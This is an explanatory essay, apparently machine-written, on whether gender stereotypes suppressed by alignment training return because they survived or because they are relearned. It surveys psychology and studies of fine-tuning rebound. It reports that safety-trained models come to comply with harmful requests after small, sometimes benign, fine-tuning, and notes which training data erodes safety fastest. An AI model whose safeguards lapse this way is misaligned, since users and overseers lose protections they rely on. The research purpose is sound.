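# Relearning or recovery: why attitudes trained out of language models come back

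## What are the two explanations for a suppressed attitude coming back?

Large language models learn from very large collections of human writing, and they pick up social stereotypes from it, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. Developers use further training to stop a model from expressing such stereotypes, but a modest amount of additional training, or sometimes only a different prompt, can bring a stereotype back. One explanation is that the model kept the stereotype and the developers' training only blocked its expression. The other is that the training removed the stereotype, and the model relearned it quickly because it still had plenty of information about what people think of nurses.

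### The nurse case

Suppose a model writes short stories about people at work in which nurses are nearly always women and surgeons nearly always men, even though users don't specify gender. The developers train it on stories with equal numbers of men and women in each job until the difference disappears. Later, a customer trains the model on a few hundred old hospital anecdotes, and the nurses in its stories are women again.

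*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes a parallel to the first two steps. ALBERT, a small language model, fills in the missing pronoun in a sentence about someone who works in a famous hospital. The original model gave "she" a much higher probability than "he" when the person was a nurse, and the reverse when the person was a doctor. After training designed to reduce bias, the gap between the two pronouns shrank considerably for both jobs.

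In pretraining, a language model learns to predict words across a vast amount of text, which is where it picks up the link between nurses and women. Fine-tuning is any later training on a smaller, chosen set of data, often example answers for the model to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one of which someone has judged better, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Alignment training is fine-tuning on demonstrations or human preferences that aims to make the model's behaviour acceptable. Training on the customer's anecdotes is also fine-tuning, but it doesn't have that aim.

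These later stages can change how often a model makes nurses women without removing the stereotype. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage. Each copy wrote narratives about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that gave a job and a level of education but no gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final stage on tasks with checkable answers. The pretrained model's occupational stereotypes persisted, because training had raised the share of women in all the jobs without removing the differences between them. Comparing a model's nurses with its surgeons is therefore a better test of whether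 it stereotypes nurses than the share of women among the nurses alone.

An *attitude* is a model's tendency to evaluate or treat a group or topic in a certain way when nothing in the prompt asks for it. *Stereotype knowledge* is a model's information that people hold or express a stereotype, whether or not the model follows it by default. *Suppression* means that a model expresses an attitude less after training, regardless of what happened inside the model. *Rebound* is the return of a suppressed attitude after further fine-tuning or under a prompt.

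### Recovery and relearning

*Recovery* means that the disposition survived suppression and something later released it. In the nurse case, whatever linked nursing to women would still be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Alignment training would have added something that kept the link from reaching the output, and the anecdotes would have undone part of that addition. *Relearning* means that the new training data taught the model the attitude again, helped by what it still knew about the stereotype. The default would have gone, but the model could still describe the stereotype, recognise it in a novel and write dialogue for a character who believes it. A few hundred anecdotes would then have been enough to turn this knowledge back into a default.

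An imaginary second model shows the difference between the two explanations. It has exactly the same stereotype knowledge as the suppressed model but has never made nurses women by default. If relearning fully explains the attitude's return, the hospital anecdotes should affect both models alike, because they have the same knowledge and their different histories should have no effect. If recovery is right, the suppressed model should change sooner than the second model, or need less data, or change in response to data that barely concerns nurses.

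Recovery also predicts that an attitude comes back in its old form, including its oddities. Suppose the original model portrayed librarians as women, following the common stereotype, and by accident portrayed pharmacists as men. The anecdotes mention only nurses. If the model goes back to portraying librarians as women, relearning could explain this, since a model that has learned the whole stereotype might extend it from one job to another. It would be much harder to get the old view of pharmacists from general knowledge, because that isn't a common stereotype, so its return would point to something left over from the model's own past.

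Both explanations predict that the attitude will return quickly, so the speed of its return does little to distinguish them unless there is something to compare it with.

A rebound under a prompt isn't always recovery. A prompt changes no weights, so the model must already have had whatever produced the stereotyped story. But a prompt that asks for a story in the style of a 1950s magazine can produce stereotyped nurses from knowledge of the stereotype alone, and a prompt containing a dozen stereotyped examples may in effect teach the model the pattern on the spot.

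Both explanations can be partly true. Alignment training may weaken a disposition without removing it, and new data may then strengthen what remains, so the speed of the rebound would come partly from the remnant and partly from the data. The mixture can also vary by subject. Training might have erased the attitude for nurses, who featured heavily in the developers' stories, but only suppressed it for midwives, who didn't. For a mixture, the useful question is how much of the rebound depends on the model having held the attitude before, which can in principle be measured.

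### Knowing a stereotype and holding it

The relearning explanation makes sense only if a model can know a stereotype without holding it. Social psychologists drew this distinction for people, but they have never fully agreed on how separate the two are.

Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, disputed the then-common view that anyone who learns a stereotype will become prejudiced. In one study, 40 White students listed the contents of the American cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it, and then completed a questionnaire on racial attitudes. Students high and low in prejudice wrote much the same lists, and two judges could not reliably tell from a list which group its writer belonged to. In another study, 67 White students anonymously wrote down their own thoughts about Black Americans. The groups differed much more in what they were willing to assert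 than in what they knew of the stereotype. Among high-prejudice students, 60% mentioned hostility or violence, compared with 9% of low-prejudice students.

A further experiment tested students when they had no chance to monitor themselves. Words flashed for 80 milliseconds away from the centre of their gaze, so that the students could not consciously identify them. For some students 20% of the words related to the stereotype, and for others 80%. The students then read about a man called Donald, whose race was not given and who did ambiguous things such as refusing to pay rent until his landlord repainted the apartment. Students in the 80% group rated Donald as more hostile (7.52 against 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10), and the effect did not differ significantly between high- and low-prejudice students. Devine concluded that the stereotype comes to mind automatically in everyone who grew up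 with it, and that low-prejudice people hold it back and put their own beliefs in its place, which takes attention and time. The stereotype stays in memory after a person's beliefs have changed, and someone who stops making the effort is likely to slip back, much as with a bad habit.

The claim of equal automatic activation is the weakest part of this. It rests on finding no significant difference among 78 students, and the flashed words mixed names for the group with words like "lazy" and "poor", so some of the effect may have come from the unpleasant words rather than from the group. Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised the evidence on several grounds and proposed a different method. The more modest finding, that knowledge of a stereotype can vary separately from agreement with it, matters most for language models.

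Devine's account of relapse fits neither recovery nor relearning neatly. The person who slips back has learned nothing new, which rules out relearning. Recovery fits imperfectly because what survived was the culturally shared stereotype, and the person's considered beliefs need not have changed back. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler (2000) gave a description closer to recovery in *Psychological Review*. They proposed that people can have *dual attitudes*, two different evaluations of the same thing, one automatic and one explicit. People endorse the explicit attitude when they have the mental capacity to retrieve it and it overrides the automatic one. The explicit attitude can change while the automatic one stays as it was, so they suggested that studies using only explicit measures may have exaggerated how easily people change their attitudes. Similarly, a developer who tests a model only by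 asking it outright whether women make better nurses may overestimate how much training has changed it.

Most of the later argument concerned the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort faces and words. In one round, White faces share a response key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant ones; in another, the pairings are reversed. A person who is faster in the first round is scored as favouring White people. Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock thought an attitude required endorsement, and they objected in 2004 that such a score may reflect only familiarity with the culture's associations. Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No place for nostalgia in science*, replied that attitudes and prejudice need not be conscious, and that critics could not dismiss implicit prejudice as mere association.

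The rejoinder by Tetlock and Arkes (2004), in *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange*, is useful beyond its original subject. They described a range of standards for calling someone prejudiced, from a belief in genetic inferiority, the most demanding, to differences of a few milliseconds in response time. They argued that where to draw the line is partly a moral question that no experiment can answer. They said it would be a serious problem for their position if the implicit test predicted that people treat equally qualified Black and White candidates differently for jobs, housing or school admission. They also objected that investigators counted agreement between implicit and explicit measures in favour of the implicit measures, but took disagreement to mean that people were skilfully overriding their prejudice.

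The recovery explanation is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat a rebound as proof that the attitude was there all along and the absence of a rebound as proof that it is well hidden. They should say in advance what result would count against it.

Nosek and Hansen (2008), in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, tested the cultural-knowledge interpretation directly. Their largest study covered 95 topics, from cats and dogs to political parties, with just over 100,000 usable sessions. Participants took the association test, reported their own preferences and estimated what most people, or their culture, preferred. Test scores had a median correlation of 0.36 with people's own preferences and 0.04 with their estimates of the culture's preferences. Most of the smaller correlation disappeared after controlling for people's own preferences. So the test doesn't seem to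 measure people's opinions about what their culture thinks.

This result is narrower than it may sound, because Nosek and Hansen separated cultural knowledge from cultural experience, which they thought could well shape the scores. A person can absorb thousands of films and conversations without being able to report what they had in common. Nosek and Hansen concluded more broadly that an association belongs to a person if it is present in the mind and influences thought or action, wherever it came from and even if the person rejects it.

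Nosek and Hansen were arguing in part against Olson and Fazio, who held that some associations are "extrapersonal", meaning that they are available in memory but play no part in a person's own evaluation. Both sides cited an experiment in which participants learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another bad, then watched children on video prefer the bad one. Participants called the children's answers silly, but their own test scores shifted towards the children's preference. Olson and Fazio's side concluded that the test picks up material that isn't part of the person's attitude, while Nosek and Hansen concluded that an association can form and have effects whether or not the person accepts it.

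The size of such effects in everyday conduct is a separate question. In *Understanding Implicit Bias*, Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski defend this field of research but acknowledge meta-analyses that found apparently low average correlations between implicit measures and behaviour. These findings make it harder to define ownership of an attitude by its consequences.

### Does the distinction carry over to a text predictor?

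There are obvious reasons to doubt that a language model resembles a person who knows a stereotype and rejects it. Such a person has beliefs that conflict with the stereotype, a reputation, and some sense of what would be fair. A pretrained model has learned to continue text by writers with all kinds of views. Its knowledge that some people regard nursing as women's work is largely an ability to predict what those people would write, and the same ability produces the stereotyped story. Devine's distinction between automatic and controlled responses also relies on limits of time and attention, which have no clear counterpart in a program that performs the same calculation for every word.

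Still, the two explanations can use the distinction between knowledge and belief without assuming that models have inner convictions. Devine separated the two mainly by changing the instructions, asking some students for the culture's stereotype and others for their own thoughts. Researchers can do the same with models by changing the prompt. Two models may be equally good at describing the stereotypes about nurses, but when asked for a story about a nurse, one may stereotype where the other doesn't. That difference seems enough to justify separate words for knowing a stereotype and applying it.

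Developers can't simply remove offensive correlations from a language model. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post that draws on a conversation with Ari Holtzman, Jessica Hullman (2024) points out that users sometimes want these correlations because of what they reveal about stereotypes or history. A model without them could not explain why so few men went into nursing or notice a slur in a job advertisement.

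If we judge attitudes by behaviour, a reasonable requirement for holding one is that it appears without a cue. The narratives that Gadhia and colleagues collected fit this requirement well, since the prompt gives a job and leaves the model to supply the gender. But few prompts are strictly free of cues. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models by having them guess the gender of a person in a sentence that mentioned a concept linked to one gender. Even when the person did not actively engage with the concept, female-associated concepts raised the rate of female guesses from 14.2% to 34.8%. Nobody had asked for a stereotype, which supports calling this an attitude. Still, stories are better evidence than quizzes, because a question about someone's *likely* gender invites a guess, and a model could make that guess from knowledge of how people write.

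An attitude should also affect decisions. Hullman describes tests in which Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and Griffiths had models assign words such as "home", "wedding", "salary" and "office" to either Julia or Ben. Models tended to give the domestic words to Julia. In a related task, a model wrote profiles of the couple and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on the home and which should lead one on management. The word associations predicted these recommendations. This is closer to the standard that Tetlock and Arkes set for people, though choosing workshop leaders from an invented couple is very different from making a hiring decision. Having models judge identical applications under different names would be a stricter test.

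Finally, the tendency should hold across contexts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that the occupational stereotypes of Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, ran in the same direction whether or not the prompt had it reason step by step. The bias was smaller with reasoning, but its pattern across occupations still correlated at 0.97 or higher with the model's underlying bias. This stability suggests a disposition rather than an accident of wording.

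The same requirement applies to claims of suppression. According to Hullman, fine-tuning changes the model's response to a certain distribution of inputs, and the new preferences largely disappear outside it. If the developers in the nurse case tested only stories, the model might have kept using "she" for nurses in translations and reference letters. There would then be little rebound to explain, because the attitude would never have gone away in much of the model's behaviour.

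### A difference of degree

A sceptic can accept all these criteria and still deny that they mark a real boundary. On this view, the model contains only probabilities for continuing text, and "knowing" and "holding" a stereotype differ only in how strong a cue is needed to bring it out. The model is said to know the stereotype if it takes a direct request and to hold it if the word "nurse" is enough, but cues can have any strength in between. Nosek and Hansen take the closest position on human attitudes, since they too refuse to sort associations in advance into a person's own and everybody else's.

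A simplified calculation shows what the sceptic has in mind. Treat the model as a blend of two kinds of writer, and let *w* be the weight it gives to stereotyping writers when the prompt is neutral. Then

P(nurse is a woman) = *w* · *s* + (1 − *w*) · *b*

where *s* is the probability that a stereotyping writer makes the nurse a woman and *b* is the same probability for other writers. Stereotype knowledge is an accurate *s*. The attitude is a high *w*. Alignment training lowers *w* and leaves *s* alone, and the customer's anecdotes raise *w* again. Now suppose that every anecdote triples the odds in favour of the stereotyping writers. A model that starts at *w* = 1/100 passes one half after five anecdotes, and a model that starts at 1/10,000 passes it after nine. One retained a hundred times as much of the attitude as the other, and the difference comes to four anecdotes. Real fine-tuning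 doesn't update odds this tidily, but the example makes it plausible that recovery and relearning could shade into each other, and that telling them apart by speed might take quite precise measurements.

The sceptic is probably right that there's no sharp line, but there are still things to find out. Even in the simplified model, *w* has some value after alignment training, and one can ask whether it is higher than in a model that never held the attitude. Another possible result would be hard for the sceptic to explain. Two models might give the same probabilities on every prompt anyone tries, with or without hints, and then respond differently to the same anecdotes because of their different pasts. This is possible because different weights can produce the same outputs. It would mean that part of the old attitude had survived somewhere that the current outputs don't show, as the strongest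 form of the recovery explanation holds.

### What turns on the answer

Whether the attitude was relearned or recovered matters more to someone deciding whether the alignment training worked than to a customer whose model has started stereotyping nurses again. The customer gets the same stories either way. If the attitude was recovered, the developers' tests made the training look more effective than it was, and the training left a disposition in place that later fine-tuning could reactivate by accident, perhaps with data that has nothing to do with gender. Developers would then have reason to look for methods that remove the disposition or keep it from forming during pretraining.

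If the rebound was relearning, the alignment training did what its developers wanted, and the model learned something new from the anecdotes. More thorough training of the same kind might not help much, because the vulnerability comes from knowledge of stereotypes that the model needs for other purposes. Later training data, and who chooses it, would matter more. Blaming the alignment method would also be unfair if a model that never had the attitude would have picked it up just as quickly.

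## How do models revert after alignment training, and what do theories of rebound explain?

Researchers have studied rebound mostly in safety training and film reviews rather than stereotypes. They fine-tune a model in one direction, then back, and measure how fast its behaviour changes. Two groups have built mathematical theories of rebound. In one, rebound results from how large the pretraining data is. The other is based on the model's current output probabilities and how earlier training changed them.

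### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024; published at ACL 2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues used the term *elasticity* for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour under further fine-tuning. Elasticity has two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment training. *Rebound*, in their narrower sense, means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it reverts when trained in the opposite direction.

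The formal definition of elasticity refers only to outputs. A model is elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment training did, brings its outputs close to those of the original model. A model that had completely lost an attitude and then relearned it from a small dataset would also fit this definition, so calling a model elastic doesn't by itself favour recovery over relearning.

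The theory treats training as compression. A model that assigns probability *p* to the next word can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/8 takes three. Learning to predict text is therefore the same task as learning to compress it. A dataset's *compression rate* is its compressed length divided by its original length, and a lower rate means the model predicts the dataset better.

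Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible texts, with a probability on every branch. When a model learns several datasets together, each branch gets the average of its probabilities in those datasets, weighted by their size. If a phrase opens 60% of the texts in a large dataset and 10% of the texts in a dataset one thousandth the size, its combined probability is 59.95%, so the small dataset has almost no influence.

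The theorem involves a large dataset D₁, which stands for pretraining, a small one D₂, which stands for alignment training, and a still smaller D₃, which stands for later fine-tuning. Let *k* be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and *l* the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the model's compression rates on D₁ and D₂, adjusted to make them comparable. When *k* is very large and *l* very small,

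dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*)

where Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor. If there was a million times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little extra data would change the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

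Intuitively, the factor *k* arises because the combined tree is nearly identical to the pretraining tree. The model already predicts pretraining text about as well as it can, so a small change to the tree barely affects those predictions. Its predictions of the alignment data are much further from optimal, so the same change affects them more.

The direction of the change is less certain than the ratio. In one statement of the theorem, γ₁ falls while γ₂ rises, but in the proof both rise. The positive signs in the proof also seem to come from a minus sign that isn't in the definition of the compression rate. Without that minus sign, both rates would fall, meaning the extra data slightly improved the model's predictions of both datasets.

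The theorem's assumptions matter more for the nurse case. It assumes that the three datasets are independent, which excludes new data that teaches an old attitude. A customer's hospital anecdotes could do this because they resemble the pretraining texts that first linked nurses to women. The theorem also describes a model that has learned all three datasets jointly, so the order of training makes no difference. It therefore can't distinguish a model that held an attitude and lost it from one trained on the same data in another order.

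### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by asking whether a model is easier to train backwards than forwards. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on one pass through a dataset and saved a copy after each third. Each copy then answered prompts it had not trained on. They trained later copies on earlier copies' answers to move the model back towards pretraining, and earlier copies on later copies' answers to move it forwards. They ran this test on three Llama models with three datasets, covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety.

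The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data, was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied a lot. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.1666 going from the last copy to the first and 0.2346 going the other way. For the same model on truthfulness, the losses between the second and third copies were 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward.

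A lower loss may have causes other than pretraining drawing the model back. The earlier copies' answers may have been easier for any model to predict, or the later copies may have retained traces of a state they had recently passed through. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help rule out the first possibility.

The rebound experiments used Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model. In one task, the models continued film reviews from their first few words, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other, they answered questions that could lead to harmful replies, and another model scored the safety of the answers. Ji and colleagues first trained copies on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then trained each copy on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones.

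Copies with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of the other copies. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound, when the model is still far from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance, when it has nearly returned.

A pull towards pretraining explains the steep fall better than it explains the reversal in ranking. If all the copies were returning to the same pretrained behaviour, they should meet there, and it isn't clear why the best-trained ones would go past the others. Training on the positive examples may have made it easier for the model to learn from the negative ones. A model trained on 10,000 enthusiastic film reviews has also learned how film reviews are written, which should help it learn to write hostile ones more quickly.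 That would be a kind of relearning in which some of the knowledge came from the alignment data.

Ji and colleagues also found that rebound increases with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly later. More pretraining had the same effect, both in copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and in copies saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. In further experiments on film reviews, they found elasticity in a 72-billion-weight model, and when preference training replaced ordinary fine-tuning in the reverse step.

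These trends fit both explanations of the nurse case. A model trained on more text may have a more firmly established tendency to portray nurses as women. But it has also learned more about the stereotype, and larger models may need fewer examples to learn almost anything. Telling the explanations apart would require measuring how quickly the larger model learns an attitude it never had.

Later work has looked for reversion after training on harmless data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They ranked the examples by gradient size, which is roughly how strongly an example changes the model's weights. An aligned Qwen model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training. That rose to 18.4% after training on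 the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% after training on the 20% closest to the median.

The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version. The KL divergence between the two versions' output distributions was 0.14 after the large-gradient examples and 0.18 after the middling ones. For a Llama model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.68. Bach and colleagues consider this consistent with elasticity, though they found only modest correlations when they checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights.

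They also found that the large-gradient examples were often tasks with very short answers, which conflicted with the aligned models' tendency to write long ones. Some of the movement towards pretraining could therefore be a change in format. A model can return to terse answers without returning to its old views about people, and a measure of overall distance would count both kinds of change.

### The rebound force and the driving force

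*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) starts from the model's current outputs rather than the sizes of its datasets. It defines an *alignment score* as the probability that the model's answer to a randomly chosen prompt belongs to a specified set, such as safe answers, positive reviews, or even harmful advice if that is what the experimenters are training for. In practice, another model judges which answers belong to the set.

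The score suits refusals better than occupational stereotypes because a single answer can be judged safe or unsafe, but a single story with a female nurse isn't biased. If the set contained all stories with male nurses, a well-aligned model would score near one half (or whatever share the developers wanted) rather than near one.

Huang and colleagues then calculate how one small step of fine-tuning changes the score. They build on *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025), which analysed how training on one example changes a model's predictions about others. A *kernel* is a table of these influences, such as how much training on a story about a nurse changes the model's predictions about a midwife. The theory assumes that the pattern of influences stays fairly stable during fine-tuning.

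The full formula adds up effects over every position in an answer, but Huang and colleagues also give a version for answers of a single token. If the kernel is the identity, meaning that each token influences only itself, the change in the score *S* is approximately

Δ*S* = η · *a*(1 − *a*) · [Σ(*gᵢ* − *hᵢ*)*pᵢ* − *a*Σ*gᵢ*² + (1 − *a*)Σ*hᵢ*²]

Here *a* is the current probability of an aligned answer, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The distributions are *g* for the model's aligned answers, *h* for its other answers, and *p* for the answers in the new training data.

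The first sum in the brackets is the *driving force*. It is positive if the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its other answers, and negative if the reverse is true. The other two terms make up the *rebound force*, which depends only on the model's own probabilities. It works against whichever kind of answer currently dominates, and it is stronger if that kind is concentrated on a few answers, because a sum of squared probabilities is largest when a single probability is close to 1.

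Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If it has only one safe answer, such as a fixed refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its safe answers are also spread evenly over ten possibilities, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The force against alignment is about eleven times as strong in the model with one refusal, although both models are equally safe at the start.

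The name "rebound force" can be misleading because this formula has no term for pretraining. If both kinds of answer are equally concentrated and the training data favours neither, the force pushes the score towards one half, regardless of the pretrained model's score. If the training data consists of the model's own typical answers, the two forces cancel exactly and the score stays where it is. The rebound force is the part of an ordinary training step that takes probability away from the model's current answers, and the new data determines where that probability goes.

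In the simplified formula, two models with the same current probabilities have the same rebound force, even if one lost an attitude in alignment training and the other never had it. In the full theory, training history can matter because the kernel depends on the weights, and two models with the same outputs can have different weights. But the theory doesn't treat the kernel as a record of past attitudes.

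### Reversal by unrelated data

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base in two stages. The *forward* stage trained the model towards a behaviour, and the *reverse* stage trained it in the opposite direction. Each stage used 8,192 training samples in the main settings. For safety, they used safe answers followed by unsafe ones. For film reviews, they used positive reviews followed by negative ones, and also the opposite order.

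In a third setting, the forward stage made the model worse by training it on bad advice. Training on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. A few steps of training on good advice then removed most of the damage.

Rebound occurred in every setting, so it isn't limited to cases where harmful behaviour was trained out. Models quickly return to good advice after being trained to give bad advice, and to their usual mix of reviews after being trained on hostile ones. Ji and colleagues had also found elasticity after swapping the order of positive and negative reviews. The return of an old stereotype after a little fine-tuning therefore doesn't by itself show that the stereotype was especially deeply ingrained.

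The two groups appear to disagree about the effect of longer training. Ji and colleagues found that models with more forward training deteriorated faster, while Huang and colleagues report that rapid rebound happened regardless of how long forward training lasted. Huang's group may mean only that rapid rebound always happened, since their theory also predicts a stronger rebound force in more strongly aligned models.

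Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about concentration directly by making four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated one refusal sentence, and the next used ten different refusals. The third contained safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the most varied set contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, including poetic and technical ones. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster in the reverse stage, even when compared at the same level of safety.

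They repeated the reversal with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers unrelated to safety. The narrower training again proved less durable. This result is more interesting for studying recovery than reversal by harmful data, because old behaviour that returns after training on unrelated data is hard to attribute to the data's content.

I expect a defender of relearning to object that Alpaca is somewhat related to harmful compliance, because it teaches a model to do what the user asks, and a model that applies this too widely will comply with harmful requests as well. Huang and colleagues had also given their models a light round of Alpaca training before the experiment, so the reverse stage reused data from their earlier training. A cleaner test for the nurse case would train the model on material with no people in it, such as recipes or chemistry exercises, and check whether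 it started portraying nurses as women again.

### Re-exposure from an equal start

Huang and colleagues added a third stage, *re-exposure*, in which they trained the model again on the kind of data from the forward stage. The bad-advice version is the closest to the nurse case because the model acquires a behaviour, further training suppresses it, and new data brings it back. Huang and colleagues call the resulting speed-up *rehearsal priming*.

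A fair comparison requires equal starting points. If a model with a long forward stage still gave slightly more bad advice when re-exposure began, it would need to change less to revert. Huang and colleagues used *score matching* to prevent this. They checked the model every 128 steps during the reverse stage, found the stretch in which its score returned to the pretrained level, and then checked every step in that stretch to choose the best match. They required a match within 0.005 for safety and film reviews but allowed 0.03 for misalignment, because that test had only 44 prompts.

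Among these matched copies, those with a longer forward stage changed faster during re-exposure, for safety, misalignment and film reviews alike. Models that behaved the same therefore differed in how readily they would change. This is the best evidence in either group's work that some trace of a suppressed behaviour remains in the model.

The published curves compare longer forward stages with shorter ones, and Huang and colleagues describe no curve for a model that had no forward stage. The comparison shows that more exposure helps more, but not how much faster an exposed model learns than an unexposed one. Models with longer forward stages may also have needed longer reverse stages to return to the pretrained score, in which case they had more practice with the whole subject. In the film-review setting, for example, even the reverse stage teaches a model to write reviews.

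A model without a forward stage does appear in a separate measurement. Huang and colleagues took the matched copies of Gemma-2-2B and calculated the average log-probability per token that each gave to the forward-stage texts. A value closer to zero means that the model finds the texts more likely. These are the results from the first of three runs:

| Forward-stage steps | Safe answers | Positive reviews | Bad advice |
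|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.376 | −3.000 | −2.318 |
| 128 | −1.152 | −2.893 | −2.080 |
| 256 | −1.103 | −2.885 | −2.111 |
| 512 | −1.064 | −2.881 | −1.925 |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | −2.874 | −2.131 |

For the safe answers, the change from −1.376 to −1.041 means that the typical probability of a token rose from about 25% to 35%. About two thirds of that gain was already there after 128 steps. The results for bad advice are less regular. In this run the longest forward stage left a smaller trace than the shortest, but in the other two runs it left a larger one.

 

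These differences are a problem for a simple version of elasticity. If reverse training had just restored the model to its pretrained state, the log-probabilities would have returned to the values in the first row. Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with elasticity, but point out that a pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain traces that depend on later training.

### What the leftover trace could be

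The proposed explanation is that training can change the alignment score separately from *g* and *h*, the distributions within each kind of answer. Reverse training restores the old score but not necessarily these distributions. When similar data returns, the driving force is stronger because the model's aligned answers still resemble that data.

That resemblance may be largely stylistic. The safe answers all came from Qwen3-8B, so a model trained on them would learn its phrasing and layout along with its caution. The unsafe answers in the reverse stage came from a different source and may have left much of that style intact. Measuring the log-probability of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmless questions would be a simple check. If it rose by a similar amount, the trace would be weak evidence about safety.

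The trace is also less hidden than in the strongest form of recovery, where no output would reveal it. The matched models had the same overall score but assigned different probabilities to particular texts, and anyone with access to those probabilities could measure the difference.

In the nurse case, suppose *h* is the distribution of the model's stories in which the nurse is a woman. The probability that the model writes such a story corresponds to the attitude, while *h* describes what those stories are like, which is closer to stereotype knowledge. A model could keep a detailed *h* while hardly ever using it. Rehearsal priming would then be evidence that the model had kept useful knowledge, which a relearning theorist could accept. A recovery theorist could reply that a model with so much of the old behaviour ready for use has kept a disposition in every sense that matters. The formula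 doesn't settle which description is better.

Ji and colleagues' theory leaves the same question open for a different reason. The pretraining data contains both the stories that gave the model its habit and the novels, histories and arguments that taught it the stereotype exists. The theorem treats them all as one large dataset, so a return towards pretraining could involve the habit, the knowledge or both.

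Huang and colleagues' theory is also hard to apply to stereotypes. They limit its account of returning knowledge to what a model learned in fine-tuning, because the assumption of a stable kernel doesn't hold for pretraining. But the link between nurses and women comes from pretraining. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) gives early training a larger role, hypothesizing that reversion follows a lasting direction set by early training. Since a model also begins to learn what people believe about nurses in early training, this direction could carry knowledge as well as habit.

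An experiment could more directly separate the effect of knowing the texts from the effect of having held the disposition by changing the forward stage. One group of models would learn to give bad advice by default, as in the existing design. Another would see the same advice only as labelled examples of what a bad adviser might write, and would never give it unprompted. If both groups then picked up the behaviour equally fast, knowledge of the texts would be enough to explain the speed. If the first group was faster even after matching for that knowledge, having once held the disposition would have had a separate effect.

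## Could a model that never held the attitude learn it just as fast?

A model that has information about a stereotype but has never followed it might learn to follow it almost as quickly as a model that used to. If so, a fast rebound would be weak evidence that the attitude had survived alignment training. The case for such fast learning rests partly on arithmetic and partly on experiments in which training on narrow data gave models broad attitudes they hadn't shown before.

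### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Leaving mixtures of the two explanations aside, it gives

P(recovery | fast) / P(relearning | fast) = [P(recovery) / P(relearning)] × [P(fast | recovery) / P(fast | relearning)]

where "fast" means that the attitude came back quickly. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone begins by thinking the two explanations equally likely, and a fast rebound has a 95% chance under recovery. If its chance under relearning is only 10%, seeing one raises the probability of recovery to about 90%. If its chance under relearning is 80%, the probability rises only to 54%. A slow rebound would be more informative in that case, since it would lower the probability of recovery to 20%.

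Treating a fast rebound as proof of recovery assumes that relearning is usually slow. The earlier blend of stereotyping writers and other writers suggests that it may not be. Suppose the stereotyping writers again have a weight of 0.01 in a model that kept the attitude, and 0.0001 in a model that only knows of it. If each training example multiplies the odds in their favour by 10, the first model passes even odds after two examples and the second after four.

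Anyone who tests the models after every fifty examples will find that both changed at once. In general, if each example multiplies the odds by *r*, the number of examples needed to reach even odds is

*n* = log((1 − *w*)/*w*) / log *r*

and this grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds. Even a weight of one in a billion would take just nine examples.

The formula also has two unknowns, the starting weight and the factor by which each example multiplies the odds. If that factor were 100 instead of 10, the model that started at 0.0001 would pass even odds after two examples, as the model that kept the attitude did in the first version. So nobody can calculate the starting weight from the number of examples without knowing the factor.

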